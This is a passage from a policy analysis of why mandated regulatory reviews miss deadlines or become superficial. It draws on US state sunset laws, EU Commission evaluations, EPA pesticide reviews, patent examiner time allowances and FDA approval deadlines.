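| Why reviews miss their deadlines | More fall due than any realistic budget covers | Governments leave posts unfilled or unfunded | Nobody who matters minds the delay |
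| Whether time pressure makes reviews less careful | Yes, and a fixed schedule keeps causing it | Yes, but more staff would cure it | Reviews are superficial even when reviewers have time |
| What should happen when a deadline passes | Approvals should continue, so that experts can work on riskier products | Approvals should expire, so that companies have to prove safety | Something must end, or nobody will take the review seriously |
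| Whether triggered reviews can replace scheduled ones | Yes, for most products, and at lower cost | No, because scheduled reviews find problems that nobody suspected | Only if those who can start a review have a reason to do so |

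## Does workload explain which state sunset laws failed?

American sunset laws are a good test of these explanations because dozens of states adopted them within a few years but gave their reviewers very different amounts of work and help. Four states passed a sunset law in 1976, about twenty followed in 1977, and Pennsylvania became the thirty-sixth in December 1981.

McMurtry credits the Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a citizens' lobby for accountable government, with refining and popularising the idea. In 1976 the group's founding chairman, John Gardner, gave a US Senate subcommittee ten principles for a workable law. Stephens (1982) reprinted them for Common Cause in *The Status of Sunset in the States*. Gardner recommended that legislatures phase in reviews and decide only after thorough preliminary studies, which existing bodies would carry out once lawmakers had strengthened them.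 Most states followed the model in outline, though Stephens observed that they often overlooked the need for enough staff and money.

Many of the states that adopted sunset laws were poorly equipped to carry them out. Daniels (1994), in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, cites Keith Hamm and Roby Robertson's finding that adoption was more likely in states with low legislative professionalism, little party conflict and a large bureaucracy. Daniels then compared how early each state adopted a sunset law with three existing rankings of how quickly it usually adopts new policies. On two of the three, states that were normally slow tended to adopt sunset laws early, although the correlations were modest (about −0.3 and −0.4). Daniels suggested that well-staffed legislatures could already supervise their agencies and had less use for a sunset law. California, New York, Massachusetts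 and Michigan were among the states that did not adopt one. Legislatures short of staff were therefore more likely both to want a sunset law and to find it a burden.

### What reviewers reported in 1981

In April 1981 Common Cause sent a questionnaire to the officials in charge of sunset reviews, mostly auditors and legislative staff, in the 35 states that then had a sunset law. All 35 replied. Common Cause had campaigned for these laws and the officials were describing their own work, so their complaints are more believable than their praise.

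The median state reviewed ten agencies a year, and the median review took about 500 staff hours. That makes about 5,000 hours a year, or a little over three people working 1,500 hours each. The average state had about four people who worked mainly on sunset reviews, so staffing roughly matched workload in a typical state. But three states spent fewer than 100 hours on a review, four spent more than 1,000, and over a third of states had nobody working mainly on reviews.

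Stephens asked the officials to choose up to two complaints that they thought legislators had:

| Complaint | Share of states |
|---|---|
| Reviews take too much time | 50% |
| Only licensed professionals respond, and they lobby to keep their own regulation | 35% |
| Reviews cost too much for what they achieve | just under a third |
| Reviews cover only small agencies, so they change little | just under a third |
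| Oversight does not need automatic termination | 18% |

When the officials were asked about their own difficulties, 52% named too little staff time, 46% named a lack of information for measuring an agency's performance, and only 9% named inadequate funding. Staff time probably came up more often than funding because many legislatures had added the reviews to the duties of existing auditors or committee staff without a separate budget, so reviewers there noticed the lost hours more than any missing money.

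The choice of agencies added to the disappointment. Most states began with licensing and regulatory boards because these were small enough to practise on. Licence fees funded many of the boards, so closing them saved the state budget almost nothing. Six states could quantify their savings, and the four that reported more than $1 million all reviewed every kind of agency. A state that narrowed its schedule to save reviewers' time might therefore drop the reviews that saved the most money.

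### States with too much to review

Alabama was the most obvious case of overload. Its law listed about 100 agencies for review over four years and added all other "units of government" without naming them or making clear when they would be reviewed. In 1977 the state's House of Representatives voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, and it did the same in 1978. The U.S. Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, wrote to Canada's auditor general that Alabama's legislature had apparently "overwhelmed itself" and could not seriously evaluate even a small percentage of the agencies. Yet Alabama kept its law, and *Sunset Legislation in the States* lists it among the ten states that still required a review of every statutory agency in 2010.

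Arkansas considered 136 agencies under its sunset law in 1979 and 89 in 1981. The legislature had already dropped the requirement that state auditors examine every agency, and fewer than a tenth were audited. In 1981 lawmakers renewed 81 of the 89 without change and ended the other eight. A bill to repeal the law, prompted partly by complaints about the time the process took, failed that year only because of a clerical error.

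Rhode Island had 36 reviews due in 1981, finished 18 and postponed the rest for lack of time. That year it also dropped its fixed schedule so that reviewers could concentrate on agencies where they expected to find something worth changing.

Most overloaded states amended their laws and did not repeal them:

- Arizona, Colorado and Florida lengthened the review cycle from six years to ten.
- Louisiana went from four years to nine, after what Stephens called "perfunctory reviews of entire departments."
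- Kansas lengthened its cycle from six years to eight and stopped requiring an audit of every agency.
- Tennessee rationed its effort. Reviewers spent 6,000 hours on the department of mental health and fewer than 50 on a review of four boards concerned with agriculture.

By 1981, legislators had introduced bills to repeal sunset laws in seven states, but only North Carolina had passed one. About a third of the states had broadened their laws by then, which suggests they did not find the work unbearable.

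### Florida and Texas

Common Cause chose Florida and Texas for closer study because both had had good experiences with sunset laws, so they were better than typical. Florida's legislative committees did the reviews on top of their other work. Between 1978 and 1980 they reviewed 62 statutes, and the legislature abolished 13, changed 37 substantially and changed 12 slightly. The reviews cost the legislature about $610,000, or nearly $10,000 a statute.

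Florida's lawmakers still ran short of time. In 1979 the sunset bills reached the floor too late in the session for either chamber to examine the other's proposals in detail. Legislative leaders planned special sessions for the following year, but the governor never called them.

Florida still managed a thorough review of its trucking regulation in 1980, when 25 statutes were due for review. Preparation had begun a year earlier. Researchers at Florida State University wrote a background study, the state auditor's office audited the regulator, and both chambers held hearings. Reviewers concluded that the rules on prices and on entry to the trade held back competition. The Florida Trucking Association lobbied hard to keep them. Each chamber passed its own bill, but they failed to agree on a final version, and the old law expired on 1 July. About nine months later, the state Chamber of Commerce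 surveyed the transport industry and the public, and at most a tenth of those questioned thought the change had done harm.

Texas gave the work to a separate body, the Sunset Advisory Commission, which had 19 full-time staff in 1981. They reviewed 28 agencies for that year's legislative session and estimated 540 hours for each, or about 15,000 of the 57,000 hours that 19 people could work in two years. The estimate may have left out hearings and help with bills, but the staff would have had time to spare even if the reviews took twice as long. In its first two rounds Texas reviewed 53 agencies, ended 14 and changed the other 39.

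One of these was the Board of Pharmacy, which dated from 1907. The commission's staff surveyed the regulation of pharmacists in all 50 states, sent questionnaires to pharmacists and pharmacies, and heard from Planned Parenthood and the Gray Panthers, a group that campaigns for older people. The new law put members of the public on the board and included a measure on generic drugs that had failed in the legislature for several years. This was an easy case because the pharmacists wanted reform. By contrast, the Texas Medical Association reportedly spent heavily to oppose changes to the medical board. Common Cause's Texas branch found that lawmakers had adopted the fewest recommendations for lawyers and real estate agents, the professions that gave them the most in campaign contributions.

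### How Texas does it now

According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), Texas law gives each agency an end date, usually 12 years after its last renewal, and the commission works through the agencies in two-year rounds.

1. The agency writes a self-evaluation report, with data on its performance and the problems it sees.
2. The commission's staff examine the agency, starting with whether the state still needs it. They take confidential comments from the public and publish a report with recommendations. In the current round this stage runs from September 2025 to January 2027, and a single review takes three to eight months.
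3. The commission, made up of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public, holds a hearing. The staff present their report, the agency responds and anyone may testify.
4. At a second meeting the commission votes on the recommendations. It can order changes in management itself, but changes to the law need a bill.
5. The legislature considers a bill for each agency between January and June. If none passes, the agency has up to a year to close.

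A few bodies, such as river authorities, undergo review but cannot be abolished through it. The Texas Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, reported in 2017 that a review takes almost two years to get from the self-evaluation to the full legislature.

Texas's review load has become lighter. The state listed 177 agencies and advisory committees in the early 1980s and now has 134 entities on the schedule, an average of 22 every two years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2021) put its staff at about 30. If each works 1,500 hours a year, they have about 4,100 hours per entity over two years, twice as many as the staff had in 1981. In the 2024–25 round they had only 13 entities to review.

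The Sunset Advisory Commission's own report, *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, counts 603 reviews since 1977. Of these, 16% led to abolition, 42 outright and 54 with the work transferred or merged. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations. The commission also calculates that the state has gained $17 for every dollar spent on it since 1985.

The savings figure deserves some suspicion. The commission expects $135 million in net savings over five years from the 2024–25 round and has already added them to its historical total. That figure depends on a single item, which the commission's staff estimated would save the state over $147 million by placing prisoners in rehabilitation programmes sooner, under a plan that the legislature ordered the prison department to write. The state will save this money only if the department writes a good plan and carries it out.

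Abolishing an agency can also move its work instead of ending it. In 2025 the Texas legislature closed the state's Lottery Commission and gave its functions to the Department of Licensing and Regulation. A sunset review a few years earlier had found that department stretched by decades of taking on new or troubled programmes.

### Colorado, South Carolina and North Carolina

Colorado and South Carolina focused on regulators, including the boards that license occupations. Reviewers of such a board normally begin by asking whether the public would be harmed without the licence, and whether lighter regulation would protect people well enough.

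In 1980 Colorado reviewed the utilities commission, the insurance division and 11 smaller bodies, mostly licensing boards. The legislature ended three of the 13, combined two, changed four and gave the remaining four one more year for further study. In 1981 the state senate rejected a repeal bill by 20 votes to 11. Lawmakers then cut the cost by dropping the state auditor's long performance audits and relying on the reviews the Department of Regulatory Agencies was already doing. March (1982), in *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976-1981*, described the process over those five years as trial and error, with some mistakes, but eventually cost-effective.

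South Carolina abandoned its sunset reviews despite a lighter schedule. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006), the state's auditors carried out 117 reviews in about 20 years, roughly six a year. They recommended ending 15 programmes or agencies, but lawmakers ignored most of this advice and only two minor ones eventually closed. The legislature ended the reviews in 1998 because they cost far more than the closures saved. The Center also blamed rigid criteria and politics for recommendations that stood little chance of being adopted. With so few reviews a year, the number of agencies can hardly have been the main problem.

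In North Carolina, an independent commission reviewed 20 programmes in 1981, and the legislature changed 19 of them. The commission had also made recommendations about the boards that oversee lawyers and doctors, and both professions objected strongly. Lawmakers took away the commission's staff and repealed automatic termination. They complained about the time and expense too, but similar complaints in Colorado and Maryland, where professions also lobbied, had led only to revised laws.

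### The twelve states that had stopped by 1990

Richard Kearney surveyed the states again in 1988 and 1989 for *Sunset* (1990), which reported some terminations and many other changes to agencies. Daniels gives Kearney's list of 12 states that had repealed or suspended their laws: Arkansas, Delaware, Illinois, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Rhode Island, South Dakota and Wyoming. Kearney suggested that these states had either found other ways to supervise agencies or lacked the professional legislature needed to keep reviewing them. A statistical comparison supported the second explanation. Every state on the list except Illinois had a legislature poorly equipped for such intensive work, typically with part-time members and few professional staff.

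Specific complaints are on record for four of the states that stopped or suspended reviews, and workload was among them in three. Lack of time was the main complaint in Arkansas and Rhode Island. In North Carolina the main complaint was lobbying, followed by time and cost. South Carolina, which stopped later, objected to the cost of reviews that led to so few abolitions.

The number of reviews alone does not predict which states stopped. Among those that did, Stephens's figures for the years up to 1981 show very heavy schedules in Arkansas, Rhode Island and New Hampshire, which dealt with 115 agencies in a single year. But Illinois, Nebraska, Nevada, South Dakota and Wyoming never reviewed more than eight in a year. Mississippi scheduled 16 agencies for review and found that only one still functioned. Indiana reviewed 55 agencies in 1981 and kept its law.

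A comparison over a longer period gives much the same result. Ten states reviewed every kind of agency in 1982. By 2010, New Hampshire had repealed its law and Rhode Island's was inactive. Arizona, Louisiana and Tennessee still reviewed everything, and the other five reviewed only selected agencies or let reviewers or lawmakers choose, though some of this narrowing may reflect new labels. Another ten states reviewed only regulators in 1982, and three of them (Montana, South Carolina and Vermont) no longer had a regular process in 2010. The groups are too small for the difference between two and three to be meaningful, but states with the broadest schedules were no more likely to abandon reviews.

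Workload explains how states changed their sunset laws better than it explains which states gave them up. Most states could relieve the pressure by lengthening the cycle or skipping agencies. Those that gave up their laws usually had an extra reason, such as an angry profession, too little to show for the expense, or a legislature without the staff for even a modest number of reviews. Kearney's finding about weak legislatures fits both the overload and staffing views, since it does not distinguish between too many scheduled reviews and too few staff. It also fits the view that nobody acts on the reports, because part-time lawmakers with few assistants have trouble using reports as well as producing them.

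"Failed" is an imprecise label. Delaware and Nevada were on Kearney's list, but both had a sunset process covering all agencies by 2010. The Center for Effective Government cites a 2001 survey in which 16 of the 32 states that had ever had a sunset process said they had eliminated it. A 2010 list shows only five repeals because it counts inactive and occasional programmes separately. The Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, based on a 2023 survey, still has a category for states where the sunset body chooses which agencies to review.

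Some laws may also have ended because they had done their job. Baugus and Bose, the economists who see sunset review as a bargaining tool, suggested that early reviews clear out the worst waste and later ones find less. Abolitions slowed after the early years. Stephens counted more than 200 by 1981, and Kearney's total was only about 325 by January 1989. A Texas senator who had served twice on the sunset commission concluded by the early 1990s that it had outlived its usefulness and proposed abolishing it. The legislature kept the commission, which has continued to find things to change.

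### What the statistics measure

Several researchers have compared states to see whether sunset laws have wider effects. The economists Russell Sobel and John Dove studied how all 50 states reviewed regulations. According to the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, they sorted reviews by who carried them out, what the reviewers looked for and whether reviews recurred or rules expired. They found little evidence that the choice of reviewer affected how much a state regulated, and only weak evidence overall that the type of review did. According to the advocacy outlet The Maine Wire (2022), a 2016 study of all 50 states found that sunset provisions are "the single most important policy" for reducing a state's regulation.

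Even if that is right, the reviews may still have been poor, because an expiry date can reduce the number of rules without anyone reading them. A count of regulations also does not show whether a renewal was careful or perfunctory.

In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, published by the Archbridge Institute and based partly on a 2025 journal article written with T. Jones, the economist Ryan Quandt concluded that expiry dates on rules bring benefits only if legislators really examine the rules and a rule lapses when they do nothing. Without intensive review and clear responsibility, Quandt wrote, the dates become "symbolic deadlines". This fits the history of Alabama, where lawmakers met the formal requirement hundreds of times in an afternoon.

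Comparisons of states with and without sunset laws can't easily show cause and effect, because states did not adopt these laws at random. If weak legislatures were more likely to adopt them, states with sunset laws may differ from their neighbours in many ways that also affect their budgets and economies. That may be why Waller's comparison of state spending found so little. Counting laws also treats Alabama's one-minute votes and Texas's 540-hour reviews as the same policy.

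Stephens measured staff hours, which come closer to showing how carefully agencies were reviewed. States that put more staff time into each review ended a larger share of the agencies they examined. Reviewers with more time may find more problems, but they may also spend the most time on agencies that were already in trouble.

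## Are deadlines missed because there are too few reviewers?

Unlike state legislatures, which could lighten an overloaded sunset schedule, the European Commission and EPA must carry out every review the law requires, and both usually finish late. More reviewers would speed up some of EPA's pesticide decisions but would help the Commission much less, because it often has to wait for information from national governments.

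### Why the Commission's reviews are late

*Ex-post review of EU legislation* examined 133 reviews that four Commission departments (environment, industry, home affairs and health) finished or had under way between 2013 and 2016. Of these, 49 were full evaluations, including nine "fitness checks", which assess several related laws together. The other 84 were narrower. Many described how governments were applying a law, and one covered the availability of mercury-free batteries for hearing aids.

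The auditors found that 69 of the 85 reviews they could compare with a legal deadline were late. The average delay was just over a year, and for evaluations and fitness checks it was just over 16 months. The real averages are probably higher, because the auditors counted the delay of unfinished reviews only up to the end of 2016.

Much of the delay has been traced to national governments. Each country has to write an EU directive into national law, apply it, and report the results to the Commission. If several governments are a year or two behind, the Commission has little to review when the deadline arrives. Governments implemented the Noise Directive late, for example, and its evaluators had so little data that they chose their case studies partly by where data existed.

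The deadlines were often badly chosen. Under the Commission's guidance, an evaluation normally needs at least three full years of data, yet one law in the sample required an evaluation three years after it began to apply. If such a law applies from January 2020, the evaluation is due in January 2023, just as the third year ends and before anyone has collected or checked that year's data. The Commission can then either be late or work with too little data, however many people it employs. The auditors also found that many laws required an evaluation after four or five years, while many others required a simple implementation report after the same time, although the two belong to different stages of a law's life.

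Data also depends on what the law requires governments to record. Of 102 laws that the auditors checked, 73 contained a monitoring clause, which obliges governments to collect information on how the law is working. Without one, reviewers have to reconstruct the figures years later. Most environmental laws had a clause (24 of 27), but fewer than half of the industry department's laws did (11 of 26). Newer laws were little better, as nine of the 34 passed between mid-2014 and the end of 2016 had none.

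Reports based on routinely supplied data come out much more regularly. The European Environment Agency published its yearly report on bathing water on 27 May 2014, 20 May 2015 and 25 May 2016. These reports require less judgement than evaluations, so they are not a fair standard for them, but governments know every year what data they have to send.

Some of the delay was the Commission's own choice. Some reviews were broader and deeper than the law required. The Commission had also committed itself to evaluating existing laws before proposing changes to them, which gave it a reason to time reviews around its next proposal rather than the legal deadline. The auditors accepted that this could explain much of the lateness, but they found little evidence that the Commission had explained the delays to the Parliament or the Council. They did not list a shortage of staff among the causes.

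### What more staff could do for the Commission

For 17 reviews in the environment department, the auditors' list gives at least a month and year for both the contractor's study and the Commission's official report. The median gap between the two, a rough estimate of how long the Commission's own part takes, was about eight months. In 14 cases, the official report came out within about a year of the study or before it.

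The longest gap between a contractor's study and the Commission's report was three and a half years. The study, on which products the EU's rules on electrical waste should cover, was dated October 2013, but the Commission published its report in April 2017, on the same day as two other reports on the same directive. By then, the Commission was not waiting for data from any government. A shortage of staff may have contributed, but a low priority or a disagreement between departments would have had the same effect.

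More staff might cut a few months from a delay of 12 to 16 months. Eight months is half of the average delay for evaluations, but staff need some of that time to check the study, consult other departments and agree on a conclusion, and a well-planned schedule would allow for it. Better dates and earlier data would probably save more time than extra staff.

More staff might improve the quality of reviews more than their punctuality. Many reviews described their methods incompletely, and only a little over a third explained why the reviewers had chosen them. The Commission had stricter guidelines for evaluations from 2015. All 14 evaluations published in 2016 covered the five required criteria, but some still explained their methods poorly. For reviews other than evaluations, Commission staff did not systematically assess the quality of contractors' studies, and more staff could correct this.

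Careful checking also takes time. In March 2016 contractors finished a study for the fitness check of the EU's two main nature protection laws. In April the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a seven-member body that checks the quality of the Commission's evaluations, found that the draft fitness check needed significant improvement. It asked for better estimates of costs and benefits and a clearer account of what the Commission's staff thought of the contractors' findings. The final version came out in December. Evaluations, which get the most checking, were later on average than the other reviews.

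More staff would not make lawmakers read the results, and the Parliament and the Council reacted promptly to only a minority of the reports. The Commission used its reviews more, basing 27 of the 32 proposals for new or amended laws in its 2017 work programme on earlier reviews. Delays can make a review less useful for this purpose. The Commission sometimes evaluates an old law while assessing options for the new one. In the two such cases it had completed in the auditors' sample, the timing affected how useful the evaluation was.

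### EPA's two kinds of decision

EPA had issued interim decisions in most of its first round of pesticide reviews but final decisions in very few. An interim decision can require new limits on use while work on endangered species and hormone effects continues, but a final decision has to wait until that work is done.

By the first deadline, 1 October 2022, 80% of the 726 cases had an interim or final decision, but only 21% had a final one. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022) lists 431 cases with interim decisions, 151 with final decisions and 144 with neither. In the 2023 budget, Congress moved the deadline to 1 October 2026, which EPA described as the deadline for final decisions.

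EPA has since added other cases that were due by the same date, mostly pesticides approved after 2007:

| Date | Cases due | With an interim or final decision | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 726 | 582 (80%) | 144 |
| April 2023 | 789 | about 610 (77%) | about 180 |
| September 2025 | 799 | 639 (80%) | 160 |

The figures for September 2025 come from EPA's *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026). The number of cases with a decision rose by 57 in three years, or 19 a year, compared with an average of 39 a year over the first 15 years. EPA had one year left to decide the remaining 160 cases, which would have required more than eight times its recent pace, even if every decision was only interim.

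The number of final decisions hardly increased. The Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns for stricter pesticide rules, counted roughly 150 among the original 726 cases in April 2026, about the same number as in 2022. To meet the deadline, EPA would have needed to make more than 570 final decisions in about six months. It met the deadline for 4-CPA, but the great majority of cases must have missed it. The products remained on sale because the pesticide statute does not let EPA cancel them without a separate procedure, as the National Law Review explained after the 2022 deadline.

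### Staffing at the pesticide office

EPA's Office of Pesticide Programs had the equivalent of 708 full-time staff in 2007, when Congress wrote the 15-year duty into law. By 2018, four years before the first deadline, it had 30% fewer, at 495. The number rose to 603 in 2021 but had fallen to 553 by September 2025.

Part of the fall in staff had little to do with a lack of money. Manufacturers pay yearly fees to keep their products registered, and these mainly fund the reviews of older pesticides. A budget rule prevented EPA from spending all the fees, and a surplus of $51 million built up while the office shrank. After Congress dropped the rule, EPA hired more people and had spent the surplus by the end of 2023, so it could no longer spend more than it collected.

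Fees provide about a third of the pesticide programme's money, and Congress provides the rest. For 2025 Congress appropriated about $138 million. This was $28 million less than the law normally requires before EPA may charge application fees, but Congress let EPA keep collecting them. That year 87 people joined the office and 98 left. EPA also transferred about 58 staff from other programmes and assigned 54 research scientists to a separate division that supports the pesticide reviews. The figure of 553 does not include these scientists.

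Only about 103 of the 553 worked on the scheduled reviews. If they had to complete 48 cases a year, as the original schedule required, they would have a little over two person-years of work for each case. It is hard to say whether that is enough, because cases differ so much in size and EPA's annual report doesn't give the hours spent per case.

Congress's 2022 law on pesticide fees required two independent studies, one of whether the office had enough staff and one of how well its procedures worked. The study of procedures came out in October 2025. When the office's director, Ed Messina, spoke to state pesticide officials in March 2026, his slides, Messina (2026), *AAPCO Meeting*, still listed the staffing study as a "Future Deliverable". They also showed that three of the office's seven divisions, including the one that assesses risks to wildlife, had an acting director and no deputy director.

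Staff numbers alone do not appear to explain the missed deadlines. From 2023 to 2025 the office had about 550 people, more than in 2018 and about as many as in 2015, but it made first decisions at half the average pace of the previous 15 years. EPA attributes this to the scientific complexity of many of the remaining cases. Any office that does its easier cases early will slow down later, even if nobody leaves.

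### What else held up the pesticide reviews

The study of procedures that EPA (2025) commissioned from the consultancy Censeo is the most detailed account of the delays. The consultants read more than 100 documents, interviewed nearly 80 EPA staff and company representatives, and listed 12 root causes of delay in the scheduled reviews. Only one of these was the number of cases. The consultants wrote that staffing had not kept pace with more than 760 open reviews. That count must include most of the cases with an interim decision, because only 160 had no decision at all. The consultants did not measure how much time each cause added, so the study does not establish which mattered most.

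The longest stage was the manufacturers' work. When EPA orders missing studies, getting them can take seven or eight years, about half of the 15-year interval. The consultants found that EPA has trouble enforcing its deadlines and that companies gain little by being prompt. Some data arrives after EPA's scientists have finished assessing the risks, so they have to revisit earlier work, which can add years.

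A manufacturer's request to be excused from a study may also wait in EPA's queue for weeks or months. If EPA refuses, the company starts the study that much later. A few more people handling these requests could therefore shorten delays recorded as the company's.

Other causes were a matter of organisation:

- EPA's scientific divisions often work on the same pesticide at different times. The estimate of how much of a pesticide gets into drinking water affects the assessments of toxicity and economic benefits, so a late estimate can force two other teams to revise their work.
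- Different divisions sometimes read the same product label separately and reach different conclusions about how people use the pesticide, which they must reconcile before EPA can decide.
- EPA designed its computer system for new applications, so staff keep track of label changes and create case numbers by hand.
- The White House budget office, which checks some decisions, may take months longer than expected.

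These faults take up reviewers' time, so fixing them would have some of the same effect as hiring. Censeo estimated that its recommendations could make the office 10 to 25% more efficient every year for several years. The basis for that estimate is thin, and Censeo had some incentive to be optimistic because it also recommended that EPA bring in outside help to carry out its proposals. EPA responded that it was considering how best to implement the recommendations.

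Scientific knowledge also changes during a review, and the longer the review takes, the more likely such a change becomes. Critics of the weedkiller paraquat have challenged EPA's interim decision in court. In November 2025, with that case still open, EPA published a new study of how much paraquat evaporates from treated fields and ordered the manufacturers to supply more data.

### Waiting for the wildlife agencies

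Most reviews that have an interim decision but no final one are waiting for work on endangered species or hormone effects. EPA has to judge whether a pesticide may affect a protected species. If it may, EPA consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or the National Marine Fisheries Service, which have backlogs and staff shortages of their own. EPA estimated in 2022 that the pesticide review and the species work together typically take at least four years per ingredient, and sometimes more than 12.

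Atrazine, one of the most widely used American weedkillers, shows how long this can take. In 2020, opponents challenged EPA's interim decisions on atrazine and the related simazine in court. By March 2026, according to Messina, the Fish and Wildlife Service had produced only a draft opinion on the two chemicals, and EPA was still sending the court progress reports.

More reviewers at EPA could prepare these cases faster, but the cases would then wait at the other agencies. EPA has tried to reduce the problem by writing general rules for groups of pesticides, such as its insecticide strategy, and by adding wildlife protections to its interim decisions. This work takes staff away from individual cases, but EPA hopes it will speed up final decisions.

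Lawsuits also take up staff time. In 2022 EPA gave a lack of resources to deal with increasing litigation as one reason for missing the deadline. Its other reasons were urgent work on disinfectants during the Covid-19 pandemic, late data from manufacturers and the complexity of the remaining cases.

### How much of EPA's delay more reviewers would remove

The cases fall into groups that would benefit by different amounts. The figures are for September 2025:

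- In 66 cases EPA had not finished a draft risk assessment. Extra scientists would help where the manufacturers' data had arrived. Elsewhere they would have to wait for it.
- At least 94 cases had a draft risk assessment but no decision. These are the best candidates for extra staff, since most of the remaining work, such as answering comments and negotiating limits with manufacturers, is EPA's own.
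- Nearly 490 cases had an interim decision but no final one, if final decisions stood at about 150. Extra staff at EPA would help only partly unless the wildlife agencies also had more.

If EPA hired more people, it would probably assign them to urgent applications first unless Congress reserved them for the scheduled reviews. New pesticide applications have much shorter legal deadlines, and the applicants pay fees. EPA missed the legal time limit on 65% of the applications it completed in 2025, so those teams are overloaded too. It made more progress on minor changes to existing products, cutting that backlog from nearly 13,000 to about 9,000 in a year.

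The review workload will also grow. Between October 2007 and September 2022, EPA approved 253 new active ingredients, each of which will need a review every 15 years. That adds about 17 reviews a year to the 48 that the original schedule required, an increase of about a third. To keep up, EPA would need a third more reviewers or would have to cut the work per case by a quarter. Censeo recommended less frequent or lighter reviews for low-risk ingredients.

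Interim decisions already bring much of the benefit of a review. By September 2025 EPA had required new limits in 392 of the 639 decided cases, but the limits were fully in place in only 89 of them. After a decision, manufacturers must submit new labels and EPA must approve them, so the work continues after EPA counts the case as decided. A staffing plan that aimed only at more decisions would move the queue from one part of the office to another.

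### The proposal to wait until 2031

In 2026 Congress considered postponing the deadline again, to 2031, as part of the farm bill, the package of agricultural laws it renews about every five years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill*, the House passed one version and a Senate committee approved another.

The Center for Biological Diversity agreed that EPA could not finish in 2026 but opposed the extension. It argued that EPA acts against dangerous pesticides only when a real deadline is close, and that the agency and the industry would return in 2031 to ask for five more years.

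The last extension gives this argument some support. After Congress allowed four more years, the number of new decisions per year fell by half, though the harder cases and the work on endangered species may explain the drop. A longer deadline would remove the legal breach, but it would not add reviewers or speed up the manufacturers' data. At its 2022 to 2025 pace, EPA would decide about 95 of the 160 undecided cases in five years, leaving about 65 without a decision of either kind in autumn 2030, a year before the new deadline.

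## Do reviewers under time pressure look less closely?

Reviews rushed to meet a deadline are harder to count than overdue ones, such as EPA's pesticide cases. To detect rushed reviews, researchers need many similar decisions, reviewers who had more time for some than for others, and a later sign of which decisions were mistaken. Reviews of state agencies and EU laws are too few and too varied for this. The European Court of Auditors could check whether EU evaluations stated their methods, but not whether longer evaluations would have reached different conclusions. Patent and medicine reviews are easier to study because one office decides many comparable files every year.

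### Patent examiners who lose time when promoted

The US Patent Office gives examiners a set number of hours for each application and cuts those hours when an examiner is promoted. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) uses those cuts to test how having less time affects examiners' decisions.

An examiner searches earlier patents and publications (prior art) and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. The examiner has an average of 19 hours per application, which also has to cover writing to the applicant, answering the reply and often interviewing the applicant's lawyer. Because the law presumes that an application qualifies, an examiner who has found no ground for refusal when the time runs out must grant the patent.

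The allowance depends on the field and on the examiner's grade in the federal pay scale. Each promotion cuts it by roughly 10 to 15%. The table shows one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex:

| Pay grade | Hours per application, compound tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 |

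Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found, in 10,000 applications filed in January 2001, that examiners with more years in the job granted more patents. A simple comparison of senior and junior examiners proves little, though, because those who stay may have been generous from the start. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their careers, using 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, so they could compare each examiner with his or her own earlier record.

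They also had to separate the loss of time from the other effects of a promotion. Supervisors assign applications largely at random, without first judging their merit, so a promoted examiner does not start to receive better inventions. Examiners reach the same grade after different numbers of years, which helps separate the effect of the time allowance from that of experience. Examiners also get pay rises within a grade that leave the allowance unchanged, which helps separate the effect of higher pay from that of less time.

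Halfway through GS-13, examiners gain the right to sign some decisions without a senior colleague's check, and at GS-14 they can sign all of them. They might then grant more patents because nobody is checking their work, rather than because they have less time. Promotions at lower grades reduce examiners' time without changing how their work is checked, so they give a cleaner comparison.

After the promotions that cut their time, examiners searched less, refused fewer applications on the basis of prior art, and granted more patents. The fall was clearest for refusals on grounds of obviousness, in which an examiner starts from an earlier publication that covers part of the invention and shows that a skilled person would have combined it with others. Former supervisors overwhelmingly said that this takes longer than showing that an invention is not new. Examiners who had only become more lenient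 would have no particular reason to drop the slower kind of refusal first.

Experience had a different effect when the researchers compared each examiner only with themselves over time. Grant rates rose during the first years in the job and then fell, and in some versions of the analysis they only fell. So years of service alone do not explain why senior examiners grant so much.

It is harder to show that the extra patents were mistakes. The 2014 paper assumed that examiners with enough time are right on average, but a novice with 45 hours may refuse good applications, and an experienced examiner may not need that long. The published version, Frakes and Wasserman (2017), tested this assumption and found that the extra patents were below average in quality. The hours are also targets that examiners may average over their caseload, so nobody knows exactly how long they spent on each file.

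Frakes and Wasserman thought time was only part of the problem. In their Hamilton Project policy paper, *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*, they proposed giving examiners more hours, limiting repeat applications for the same invention, and ending the financial reward the office gets from granting patents when its fee income is short.

### Medicines approved just before a deadline

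In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The FDA had to decide nine in ten applications on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fee income. The limit was six months for "priority" drugs, which treat a serious condition that has no good treatment or treat one better than existing drugs do. For other drugs it was twelve months, which Congress cut to ten in 1997.

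Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines had more safety problems after going on sale. FDA officials disputed the finding. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues re-examined it in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using data from a longer period.

They first checked whether the deadlines changed when FDA made decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely FDA was to approve a drug that it had not yet approved. Under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before 1992 there was no such peak. For other drugs, approvals bunched around month twelve when that was the deadline, and around month ten after the deadline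 changed. Since the bunching moved with the deadline, the deadline almost certainly caused it.

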